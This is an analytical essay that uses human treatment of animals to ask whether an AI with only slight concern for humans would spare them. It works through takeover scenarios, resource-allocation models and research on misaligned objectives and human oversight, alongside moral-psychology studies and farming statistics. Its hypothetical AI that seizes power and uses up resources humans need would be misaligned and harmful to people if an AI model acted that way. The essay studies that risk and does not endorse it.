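# Human treatment of animals as a test of whether partial concern protects weaker beings

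## The comparison between animals under humans and humans under AI

Humans hold power over nearly every other large animal on Earth, and most people care about animals to some degree. They dislike cruelty, keep pets and support laws against the worst treatment. They also farm animals by the billion, take over land that wild animals need and have driven many species extinct. This record bears on whether partial concern from a stronger party keeps weaker beings safe. Weaker beings here are those who cannot stop the stronger party from doing as it likes with them, and partial concern means that the stronger party gives their interests some weight for their own sake, but much less than it gives its own. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) care about this question because humans may one day be the weaker party.

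The comparison is usually that humans do more or less what suits them with animals, and an AI far more capable than humans would do the same with humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made it in a news interview in 2026. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article from an animal-rights group, quotes him describing an AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". This AI gathers power, uses up resources that humans need and leaves the world uninhabitable for them, with the excuse that "it's nothing personal". One of the anchors added that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison for any that might follow, though she does not hate ants. In a separate interview with Tucker Carlson that September, Soares described a more basic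 problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans at all.

Soares was describing an AI with no concern for humans, and the anchor seems to have had none for the ant. Such an AI would be dangerous regardless of how humans have treated farmed animals. Human treatment of animals is a more interesting case because humans generally have some concern for them, yet much of the harm happens anyway.

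A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on the existential risks of AI, calls a system aligned if its conduct fits the values of some chosen party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humankind. A misaligned AI need not bear people any ill will, and it might still have some regard for them. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes. Alan Turing expected something of the sort in 1951. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Those who compare humans under AI with animals under humans mostly assume a takeover and ask what the AI systems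 would do next.

### Where the idea came from

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) foresaw an "explosion" in which machines design better machines and take over all the problems of science. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That passage does not mention animals, but the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited Good with a rule that applies to them, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

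Vinge called the meta-golden rule wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends did not believe it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state. Ordinary reciprocity works because the person you treat well can return the favour or withhold it. Under the meta-golden rule, a human spares a pig and hopes that a machine will spare the human, but the pig cannot return the favour and the machine has no obligation to return it on the pig's behalf. Vinge still thought that if humans managed to follow the rule, that would be some sign that this sort of kindness is plausible in the universe. His inference treats human conduct as evidence of how a strong mind treats weak ones, and it is the only such evidence available.

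*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) suggests what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might gain from treating humans well. Under a principle Van Belle calls "recurprocity", it might do so in the hope that its own, still more powerful successor will treat it well in turn. This gives the ASI a self-interested reason only if it expects a successor it cannot control and believes that its own conduct will influence that successor. Van Belle assigns the principle high confidence while stating that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles he lists. He assigns the same high confidence to a principle he calls speciesism, under which a superintelligence puts its own needs above those of humans because it regards them as a less sentient species. The word more usually means giving a being's interests less weight because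 of its species. The two principles can both hold, and an AI that followed both would have something very like partial concern.

Vinge also used animals to predict that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He was replying to Good, who had hoped such a machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the worst outcome, and asked readers to consider the different ways in which people relate to animals. He thought the cruder physical abuses were implausible. He worried more that minds of roughly human ability would run as components inside larger systems, with some of these minds doing nothing but signal processing.

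Gorillas later became the standard example. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. Both remarks are about dependence, and a dependent being can still be treated very well. The historian Yuval Noah Harari addressed treatment directly in *Homo Deus*, where he told readers who wonder how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to look at how people treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He granted that the analogy is imperfect but defended it as the best one people can observe rather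 than imagine.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) used examples of how people treat animals to argue that machines could endanger us without hating us as they do in films. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. Hunters killed off the sea mink without planning to exterminate it, and road builders do not hesitate to destroy an anthill in the way of a motorway. These examples are fair, but they give little support to Eden's further claim that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the stronger beings may be. People treat dogs and pigs very differently, for reasons that have little to do with which is cleverer.

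### The argument step by step

The passages above leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. Humans have partial concern for animals.
2. Humans hold decisive power over animals.
3. When the interests of humans and animals conflict, animals fare badly.
4. A powerful AI with partial concern for humans would stand in the same relation to humans as humans do to animals.
5. So when the interests of that AI and of humans conflict, humans would fare badly.

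A conflict of interests, in this argument, is a case in which the stronger party gains something by an act that harms the weaker.

Evidence that humans have partial concern for animals comes from surveys, laws and spending. In his review of work on animal ethics, Van Belle finds that the public, professionals and policy makers generally favour reducing the suffering of animals that may be sentient and giving them legal protection, though far less than humans have. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers even lobsters and octopuses. What people pay for and give up shows more about how much weight they give animals than survey answers do, because answering a survey requires no sacrifice.

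Human power over cattle and gorillas is obvious, but human power over ants is less so. Poison can clear ants from a kitchen, but it leaves the world's ant population about where it was, and long campaigns against rats and mosquitoes have not eliminated either. Small animals that breed fast and hide well keep a good deal of independence. Humans are large, breed slowly and live in places that are easy to find, so the animals over which human power is nearly complete are the better comparison for humans under AI.

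Showing that animals fare badly in conflicts with humans requires slaughter statistics, descriptions of how farmers house their animals and lists of extinct species. These cover two sorts of harm, which do not carry over to AI equally well. Farmers harm pigs by using them. The road builder harms the ants as a side effect of pursuing something else, as do people who clear forest for crops. An AI would harm humans by use only if it wanted their bodies or their labour. Rise for Animals does fear "human farming", with people bred and slaughtered as commodities. Eden, commenting on the film *The Matrix*, in which machines farm people for electricity, points out that a human body generates about as much as a potato and needs far more upkeep. Vinge's captive minds do have work to do. Side-effect harm requires only that humans occupy land or depend on an environment that the AI would put to another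 purpose, which is the outcome Soares describes.

The fourth premise has to rest on indirect evidence because no one has observed an AI with decisive power over humans. It combines three claims. The first is that AI could become that powerful. In a conversation with the podcaster Jim Rutt, Soares argued that "intelligence" in this context refers to what separates humans from mice, the ability that let humans build nuclear weapons, and has little to do with what separates "nerds from jocks". He added that a nuclear weapon never tries to make itself more explosive or to escape containment, implying that an AI might do both. The second claim is that the AI would have partial concern for humans, which needs evidence about what training produces. The third is that the relation between AI and humans would resemble the relation between humans and animals in the respects that matter. Critics have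 proposed at least three differences: sparing humans might require almost no sacrifice from a powerful AI, AI learns from human writing, and AI would start out within human laws and markets.

People also object that animals did not create humans, whereas humans create AI. The usual answer is that developers of neural networks set up a training process that searches for a program that scores well, rather than writing the system line by line, and that they understand the result poorly. This makes the two cases more alike, but developers still have influence over AI that gorillas never had over how humans turned out. They can choose what to train on, test the resulting system and decline to release it.

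Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if power and a low weight on animals' interests explain what has happened to animals. Some of the explanation may be peculiar to humans, who like the taste of meat and spread over the whole planet before most of them considered conservation. Humans are also the only stronger species available to study, and one case is a poor basis for a law about stronger parties in general. But human power over animals and concern for them have varied a great deal between species and between periods, and comparing these can help separate the effect of power from the effect of concern. For example, steam engines and the explosive harpoon greatly increased human power over whales, and concern for whales grew later.

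### The same record as grounds for hope

This history can be read as good news, because most of the animal species that existed a few centuries ago still do. People pay for reserves, rangers and breeding programmes to protect animals they will never see. Mountain gorillas have grown in number since the 1980s under close protection, which somewhat weakens their use as an example of doom. Humans have preserved gorillas while giving them only a small weight, so an AI that gave humans a small weight might preserve humans too.

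Van Belle also appeals to an insurance principle. He argues that advanced beings would protect older species because they would understand that certain qualities disappear when a species does, especially if a machine without a biological body could not reproduce some human experiences. He again assigns high confidence to a claim for which he has no data, and preserving those qualities would require rather few humans.

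People who draw hopeful conclusions from the comparison often look at whether species survive, while those who draw gloomy ones look at how individual animals fare. A species can do well by the first measure and badly by the second, as chickens do, since they are numerous but nearly all have wretched lives. Many other species survive because they had nothing humans wanted or lived where humans did not care to go, so their survival is not evidence of concern. The hopeful conclusion is supported only by cases in which people stood to gain from harming an animal and held back for its sake.

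### Moral argument, prediction and possibility proof

Some people use the comparison to argue about what a stronger party is entitled to do. Sam Tucker of the group Open Paws, quoted by Rise for Animals, says that people often justify their treatment of animals by their greater intelligence, and that an AI trained to think the same way would probably not treat humans well. This is partly a forecast and partly a demand for consistency. If superior intelligence entitles humans to use pigs, it would also entitle a more intelligent machine to use humans. A natural reply is that any superintelligence would see the enormous moral difference between killing a person and killing livestock, but if that difference rests on mental capacity, a machine that accepted the reasoning could place itself above humans on the same scale.

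The reply holds if moral status has a ceiling, which philosophers first debated with biologically enhanced humans in mind. Allen Buchanan (2009) held that personhood is a threshold, so any being with the capacities that make it a person has full moral status, and being much cleverer adds nothing. Jeff McMahan (2009) took seriously the possibility that there is a status above persons. If greater psychological capacities explain why persons rank above animals, it is hard to see why the ranking should stop at humans. Nicholas Agar (2013) argued by induction that such "post-persons" are possible. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more, so there may well be a further step, even if persons cannot say what would qualify a being for it. He concluded that it would be wrong to create post-persons, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary persons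 for their benefit. Thomas Douglas (2013) also rejected Buchanan's defence but was less alarmed. He allowed that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the distribution of that immunity across all beings getting any worse.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) applies the question to machines. It defines superhuman AI as similar to humans in every morally relevant respect except that it vastly exceeds them in at least one. If people would save a baby from a burning house before a dog, they may have to accept that such an AI should be saved before them, unless everyone above some threshold has equal moral status. Depending on the theory, the paper notes, some unfamiliar kinds of AI might count as our superiors, as our equals or not as persons at all. The threshold view seems safer to build institutions on, though Agar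 is right that humans are hardly neutral judges of where the top of the scale lies. Neither view predicts how an AI would treat humans, because a higher moral status might permit an AI to put its own interests first but would not motivate it to, and an AI that cared little for humans would not need permission.

The same gap between judgement and conduct weakens the "Shepherd Test" proposed in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025). The test assesses whether an AI recognises the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans, for example by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy, and whether it then avoids doing so. Recognising a wrong is easier than avoiding it, and many people who can explain what is wrong with battery cages still buy eggs from caged hens.

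When the comparison is used to predict how a stronger party will act, any difference between the two cases can weaken it. For example, the prediction is weaker if an AI would give up far less by sparing humans than humans give up by sparing pigs. A prediction also needs an estimate of how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, and we can't derive a probability for another kind of agent from the history of one species.

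Human treatment of animals is a possibility proof that a powerful being with some concern for weaker ones can still do them great harm. It refutes the general claim that any such being can be trusted not to, even if humans and AI differ in many ways. A defender of that claim can still make a narrower one, that power with some concern is safe wherever the stronger party would give up almost nothing by sparing the weaker. Caged pigs do not refute the narrower claim, since cheap bacon is worth something to the people who eat it. Testing it requires sorting cases by how much humans would have had to give up to avoid the harm.

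## What partial concern is and when it changes a decision

Sorting cases by what humans would have had to give up requires a way to set that sacrifice against the harm. A simple decision rule is enough for most purposes. Suppose that harming a weaker being would bring the stronger party a gain g and cost the weaker being a loss L, both in the same units. The stronger party gives this loss a weight w, where a weight of 1 would mean that it minded the loss as much as an equal loss of its own. It spares the being only when

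w × L > g

The left side is how much the stronger party values sparing the being, and g is what that party gives up by sparing it. Partial concern is any weight above zero but far below 1.

Suppose a farmer could put a hen in a cage, where life would be as bad for her as a loss of $100, and he gives her losses 0.01 of the weight he gives his own. Keeping her out of the cage is then worth $1 to him, so he uses the cage if it saves him $2 but not if it saves him 50 cents. He cares about the hen equally in both cases, so his concern alone isn't enough to predict how he will treat her, and seeing her in the cage wouldn't show that he has no concern for her.

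A weight of 0.01 protects the hen completely when the cage saves less than $1 and not at all when it saves more, rather than giving her one per cent of the protection that equal concern would. At $2, a farmer with no concern for her would treat her the same way. Having more hens doesn't change the decision, because the savings and the harm grow in proportion. With a million hens, the farmer cages them all and accepts $100 million worth of harm for a gain of $2 million.

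The gain g has to be the extra gain over the best alternative that does no harm. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place he can swing it has a cow in front of it, and the swing would smash her skull. He could touch his toes instead and enjoy it less, so he gains only the difference in enjoyment by killing the cow. Nozick applied the same reasoning to meat. He believed that Americans could eat equally healthy diets without it at no greater expense, so they gained only the extra pleasure of the taste, and he concluded that this did not justify eating animals. A better harmless alternative lowers g, so it can make a weaker being safer even if no one cares more about that being.

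Nozick also asked whether it would be all right to snap your fingers to music if you knew the snap would kill 10,000 contented cows. Very slight concern for the cows is enough to decide against snapping, because the harm is large and the gain is trivial. If each death is a $100 loss, someone who gives the cows' losses a weight of 0.01 would count the deaths as a $10,000 loss. With a weight a thousand times smaller, the loss would still be $10, which is more than most people would pay to snap their fingers.

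In practice, w is hard to tell from L. If a farmer would cage the hen for $2 but not for 50 cents, we learn only that sparing her is worth between 50 cents and $2 to him. He may give her suffering very little weight, or he may give it more weight but believe that hens hardly mind cages.

### Indifference and usefulness

An indifferent agent has a weight of zero, so it will harm a being for any positive gain. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the hope that an AI of this kind might let people live because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. Under the decision rule, this hope requires the gain g to be zero or less, so nothing people occupy or use can have any value to the AI.

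Instrumental care can look like concern. An almond grower who keeps bees for pollination shelters and feeds them, and would do so with a weight of zero, because dead bees would cost him his crop. If v is the value of the services that a being provides, the stronger party spares it when

w × L + v > g

While v is large, w makes no difference to what the stronger party does, so an observer can't learn much about w from good treatment. A cheaper substitute can reduce v enough for w to matter. Working horses lost most of their v when farmers bought tractors, and afterwards they depended on whatever w their owners had. Usefulness also protects only what is useful, so a beekeeper who needs a productive colony will kill an ageing queen and replace her with a younger one.

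Immanuel Kant's case against cruelty to animals was instrumental in this sense. He held that animals do not matter in their own right, since they are not rational, but he disapproved of gratuitous cruelty because it could make people more willing to harm other people. Nozick found this puzzling. He argued that if animals counted for nothing, someone who understood the difference between animals and people should be able to kill animals without becoming more dangerous to people. He asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around.

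### Small weights and small shares

The hen's case is a single yes-or-no decision. A stronger party with a budget also has to decide how much to spend on weaker beings. An agent that gives their interests a weight of one per cent may or may not spend about one per cent of its budget on them, depending on how fast the value of further spending falls.

Let x be what the agent spends on its own goals and y what it spends on the weaker party, where x and y add up to a fixed budget. Suppose first that returns diminish, so that every doubling of either amount is worth the same. The agent then maximises

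U = (1 − w) log x + w log y

The stronger party does best when the last dollar spent on each side brings the same benefit. If it spends x on its own goals and y on the weaker party, those benefits are (1 − w)/x and w/y. Setting them equal makes y a share w of the budget. With a weight w of 0.01 and a budget of $1 million, the weaker party gets $10,000.

If returns never diminish, the agent maximises

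U = (1 − w)x + wy

When the agent moves a dollar from its own goals to the weaker party, it now loses 1 − w and gains w, so it is worse off whenever the weight w is below one half. The weaker party therefore gets nothing, whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.49 and however rich the agent becomes.

An agent can also combine the two forms, since its own wants may level off while its concern does not, or the reverse. The table gives the results for a weight of 0.01.

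| Returns on the agent's own goals | Returns on helping the weaker party | Weaker party's amount from a budget of 100 | Weaker party's amount from a budget of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Diminishing | 1 | 10,000 |
| Constant | Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Diminishing | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Diminishing | Constant | 1 | 999,901 |

An agent with a weight of 0.01 may thus give the weaker party nothing, a small fixed amount, one per cent or nearly everything. The result in the first row depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes the first bit of help infinitely valuable, so an agent with that formula could never leave the weaker party with nothing.

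These differences matter for how Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has argued with Soares about whether an AI would keep humans alive, defines kindness. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to satisfy the wishes of weak agents. He thinks humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to whatever weak agents happen to exist. He grants that people kill cows, but says they do it to achieve something else and would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit.

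Christiano also describes the same quantity as the weight an agent gives this part of its preferences relative to the rest or, if the agent resembles an economy of smaller agents, as the fraction of them that are kind. With logarithmic returns, the weight equals the share of the budget this part receives, but with constant returns the two are almost unrelated. In the economy of smaller agents, the result is the same as with logarithmic returns if each member controls its own part of the budget, because the kind members can spend theirs as they like. If the members decide everything by majority vote, a kind minority may get nothing.

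Ryan Greenblatt also measured slight caring by resources in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He meant a willingness to use between a billionth and a trillionth of everything the AI has, which he thinks would probably be enough to keep humans alive. A reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans may not give them even a slight share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, unless she has a separate taste for variety. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to one without them, other things being equal, and still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humans.

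The reader added that a slight preference is even less effective in long plans. Suppose an AI chooses its second-best option, say, one time in ten. In a plan that takes ten separate choices, it has ten chances to return to the option it prefers, so it would carry out the second-best plan about once in ten billion attempts.

Greenblatt replied that he would call the peach buyer's attitude to apples a slight preference. By caring, he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions an agent actually faces. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not care in this way. But he thought that humans clearly do, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

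Defining caring as a readiness to pay settles the matter in Greenblatt's favour only by assuming that an AI with some regard for humans would care in this way, which is what the reader doubted. Most human wants level off. A person with ten houses has little use for an eleventh, so even a small concern for animals can lead them to spend some of their money on animals instead. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible might never reach a point where more was of little use to it. What people spend on animals would then be a poor guide to what the AI would spend on people, even if it gave people's interests the same weight that people give animals' interests.

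### A small weight compared with none

If a small weight can lead to an allocation of zero, it may seem no better than no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to things that have no weight. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot, which then maximises an objective based only on those. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once these are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

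Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's work reaches a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so it would not have finished. They call this result unsurprising. It may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable.

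Their main theorem gives two conditions under which partial concern is intolerable, meaning that the robot eventually leaves the human below any given level of well-being. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the robot's list must be able to fall far enough. Under suitable assumptions, the first condition holds, for example, if each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Choosing the list more carefully does not help as long as it still leaves something out.

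They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. As the system optimizes this objective, total value rises at first and then falls, and this happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

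The same example shows how little a small weight can do. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. An even split would give each of the four attributes a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the designers now add diversity and well-being to the objective with a weight of 0.01, each rises from zero to about 0.07. The theorem no longer applies, because the objective now includes all four attributes, but users would hardly notice the change. If the limit were on the sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, the small weight would have no effect.

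So giving a weaker party's interests a small weight is better than giving them none mainly when the first gains take little to provide or are especially valuable. It can spare a being the very worst treatment but still leave it far worse off than equal concern would.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the damage. The human could keep watching the robot and regularly give it a new objective. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the human's reaction time. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. Both methods require the human to keep control of the robot. A hen cannot change the farmer's objective, because weaker beings by definition have no such control over the stronger party.

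The other remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that its objective leaves out. Every gain in its score is then a real gain for the human. This rule is hard to follow because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. But it would protect those things without anyone having to decide how much each is worth.

### Weights and constraints

Such a prohibition is a constraint, a rule against harming that holds however large the gain. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, a set of course notes, explains that for Nozick rights are "side-constraints", limits on what anyone may do to another person. A farmer with a constraint against cages would not cage the hen even if doing so saved him $2 million.

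A constraint and a very large weight give different answers when the only way to prevent a harm is to inflict a smaller one of the same kind. Suppose killing ten pigs would save a hundred others. The deaths count for 10 × w × L and the lives saved for 100 × w × L, so the benefit is ten times the harm at any weight above zero. An agent that only weighed losses would kill the ten, and would do the same if all the animals involved were people instead, whereas an agent with a constraint against killing would refuse.

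Nozick used the difference to state a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to use or sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to other animals or to people exceeds the animal's loss, but forbids sacrificing a human being for the benefit of others. He thought the position "too minimal", partly because humans might be "utility devourers" who always gain far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses. Animals would then lose nearly every conflict even though their losses had full weight. In the decision rule, a weight of 1 doesn't protect the weaker party if the stronger party's g always exceeds L. Humans could face the same problem with a very powerful AI, even if it weighed their interests equally with its own.

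Philosophers have often assumed that Nozick's slogan describes the common-sense view. In *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, Kahane and Caviola cite Shelly Kagan, who expected most people to accept killing one rabbit to save five, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues tested this assumption in ten studies with 4,662 participants, reported in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020).

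One of the studies asked 905 Americans to imagine a rare virus that is about to kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy individuals who would otherwise live. Each participant read about one species and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). Participants also stated how many individuals the act would have to save to be permissible, or answered that it never would be.

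| Species | Average rating | "Never right" | Typical number needed to justify killing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people have constraints against harming animals as well as humans, and that these constraints weaken as people value the victim less. The ratings for animals were too far from 7 for people to be simply weighing losses when animals were at stake, and the scores for pigs and humans differed too much for people to be applying the same constraint to every species. About a third of those who read about humans named a number of lives that would justify killing ten, so they were not strict Kantians even about humans.

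Another study, with 113 participants, separated reluctance to do harm from the wish to save as many as possible. The reluctance was much stronger for humans than for pigs, while the wish to save more did not differ significantly between them. The slogan fit the answers better in a study that posed the choice briefly and abstractly, with no story about a virus. Of its 142 participants, 80% called it right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, 51% said the same of killing ten humans to save a hundred humans, and 4% of killing ten humans to save a hundred pigs. Kagan's guess about rabbits was therefore a fair prediction of the majority view. But people who were only counting pigs would not have given killing the ten pigs an average rating of about 5 out of 7, nor would 18% have said it was wrong no matter how many other pigs it saved.

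Beliefs about animals' minds explain only part of the gap between humans and animals. In the vaccine study, participants who scored higher on a scale of speciesism also tended to think that animals suffer less, so a low w often comes with a low estimate of L. To test whether this explained the whole gap, Caviola and colleagues compared puppies that feel extremely strong pain with human patients in a permanent vegetative state who feel nothing. Participants were more averse to harming the puppies, but they still judged it more permissible to kill ten puppies to save a hundred than to kill ten patients to save a hundred (3.80 versus 3.10), so species membership appears to matter independently of beliefs about suffering.

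Most of these answers were hypothetical, but one study involved the participants' own time and money. At the University of Oxford, 200 students read about a planned experiment that would cause pain to either 50 young pigs or 50 human infants, and lead to a medicine for thousands of others of the same kind. The students could write arguments against the experiment for a group that opposed it, and could give the group some of their £3 payment. For infants, 38% helped with the writing and the average gift was 52 pence, compared with 19% and 21 pence for pigs. Someone who cared about pigs only by weighing losses should have wanted the experiment to go ahead, since it would help far more pigs than it hurt. The gifts for the pigs suggest that some students were willing to pay to uphold a constraint, although a few may have doubted that the medicine would work.

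The participants in these dilemmas had nothing to gain from the harm, whereas the farmer with the hen does. Two of the studies came closer to his position. In one, participants rated acts that killed more individuals than they saved but brought the person responsible a selfish benefit, such as money. The ratings were 2.73 when the victims were pigs and 1.66 when they were humans. In the other, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it is acceptable to kill a pig if one has a strong personal preference to do so. The average was 3.16, which is mild disagreement, compared with 1.56 for killing a human and 4.95 for destroying a chair. The same people agreed quite firmly, at 5.76, that it is acceptable to own a pig.

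## Farmed animals and the gap between what people say and what they do

In the study by Caviola and colleagues, most of the people who mildly disapproved of killing a pig for personal preference probably eat pork. Farming is the plainest conflict of interests between humans and animals, because giving animals less space and care is much of what makes meat cheap. It also involves the most people, usually several times a day.

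### How many animals, and how they live

Farms and slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about eleven for each person alive, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, from Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, reports a rise of 1.85% over 2023, about twice the growth of the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came next at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. Small animals make up most of the count because each yields so little meat. It takes well over a hundred chickens to replace one cow, so someone who switches from beef to chicken for the climate causes many more deaths.

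The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers estimate their number from the tonnage and a typical weight for each species. The Humane League's *eight factory farming facts you need to know* gives a range of 78 to 171 billion farmed fish killed each year. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives one estimate of 77 billion and another, by Mood and colleagues (2023), that is nearly twice as high. Fishing boats catch perhaps another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, according to *How many animals are farmed and slaughtered each year*, a page of research notes that credits the figure to Mood and Brooke (2024). Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) treats the habit of counting fish in tonnes as a sign of how little attention their welfare gets, and the range of about a trillion fish in the wild-catch estimate supports that view.

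Nobody keeps an official count of animals on factory farms, and "factory farm" has no fixed definition. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, estimates the US share by applying the government's thresholds for a "concentrated animal feeding operation" to the number of animals per farm in the agricultural census. Such a farm confines its animals for at least 45 days a year and has more than a set number of them. A medium-sized one has 300 to 999 cows, or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens. The institute estimates that 99% of US livestock lived on factory farms in 2022, including about 75% of cattle and more than 98% of pigs and laying hens. The thresholds don't take into account how much space each animal has, so large farms with spacious barns would also qualify, though there are probably few of them.

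The institute's worldwide estimate is 74% of land animals, or about 23 billion of the 31 billion alive at any time. This estimate is weaker because it relies heavily on figures from the Worldwatch Institute whose method is unclear. Our World in Data finds it reasonable because it is lower than the US share, as one would expect. The share of animals killed in a year is probably higher, because chickens are the land animals that farmers most often keep intensively. Farmers kill most meat chickens before they are two months old, so several flocks pass through a shed in a year. Including farmed fish raises the 74% estimate to above 90%.

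Size and confinement are only rough guides to how well an animal lives. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes some ordinary practices. Farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, which distresses both, and they commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. They do these things to save money or prevent losses.

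### What people say about it

In a 2015 Gallup poll, about 1,000 US adults chose among three statements about animals. Of these, 62% agreed that animals deserve some protection from harm and exploitation but that it is still appropriate to use them for the benefit of humans, a view close to a definition of partial concern. Another 32% said animals deserve exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and only 3% said animals need little protection.

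Very few Americans eat as if they believed in equal rights for animals. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan, and the figures had changed little in two decades. Even if all of them belonged to the equal-rights group, at least three-quarters of that group would still eat meat. Vegetarianism is much more common in India, where 39% of adults described themselves as vegetarian in a large survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2021, so a whole society can treat meat as optional. Religion is a large part of the reason, and Indians who avoid meat generally still drink milk.

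Europeans also say they want better treatment for farmed animals. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of March 2023, 84% of about 26,000 respondents across the European Union said their country should protect the welfare of farmed animals better than it does now. When asked about paying more for products from farms with better welfare, 60% said they would, but most of these would accept a rise of no more than 10%. The second answer is more informative because the question involved a price, though respondents did not have to pay it.

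Some people who eat meat support bans that would stop them from eating it. In 2017 the institute behind the 74% estimate surveyed 1,094 US adults, of whom 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University doubted these results, but got much the same ones when they repeated the question. They then asked supporters whether they had known that they would be unable to eat meat without slaughterhouses, and about three-quarters said yes. Many supporters were probably expressing dislike of what happens in slaughterhouses, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of Americans want to give up meat by law. Their concern may be sincere, but the survey didn't measure what they would give up for it.

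### How eating meat affects beliefs about animals

Psychologists call the combination of caring for animals and eating them the "meat paradox". One way people can live with it is by believing that the animals they eat matter less, or feel less, than others do. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, tested whether eating meat can produce such beliefs. Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts, then reported how much moral concern they felt obliged to show animals and what moral status and mental life they thought a cow has. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation towards animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced how capable of suffering they thought the cow was, but only indirectly.

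The experiment randomly assigned who ate beef, so the difference cannot have arisen because people who think little of cows choose to eat them. However, it measured opinions within minutes of a snack, and a brief shift in a rating is very different from a settled belief.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this with three studies in *Don't mind meat?*. In the first, participants attributed less of a mind to animals they considered suitable to eat. This could mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds. The other two studies avoided this ambiguity by keeping the animal the same and changing the situation. According to *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024), meat eaters attributed less mind to a farm animal that was going to become meat than to one grazing in a field. People who expected to eat beef shortly also lowered their estimate of the animal's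 mind, while people who expected an apple did not.

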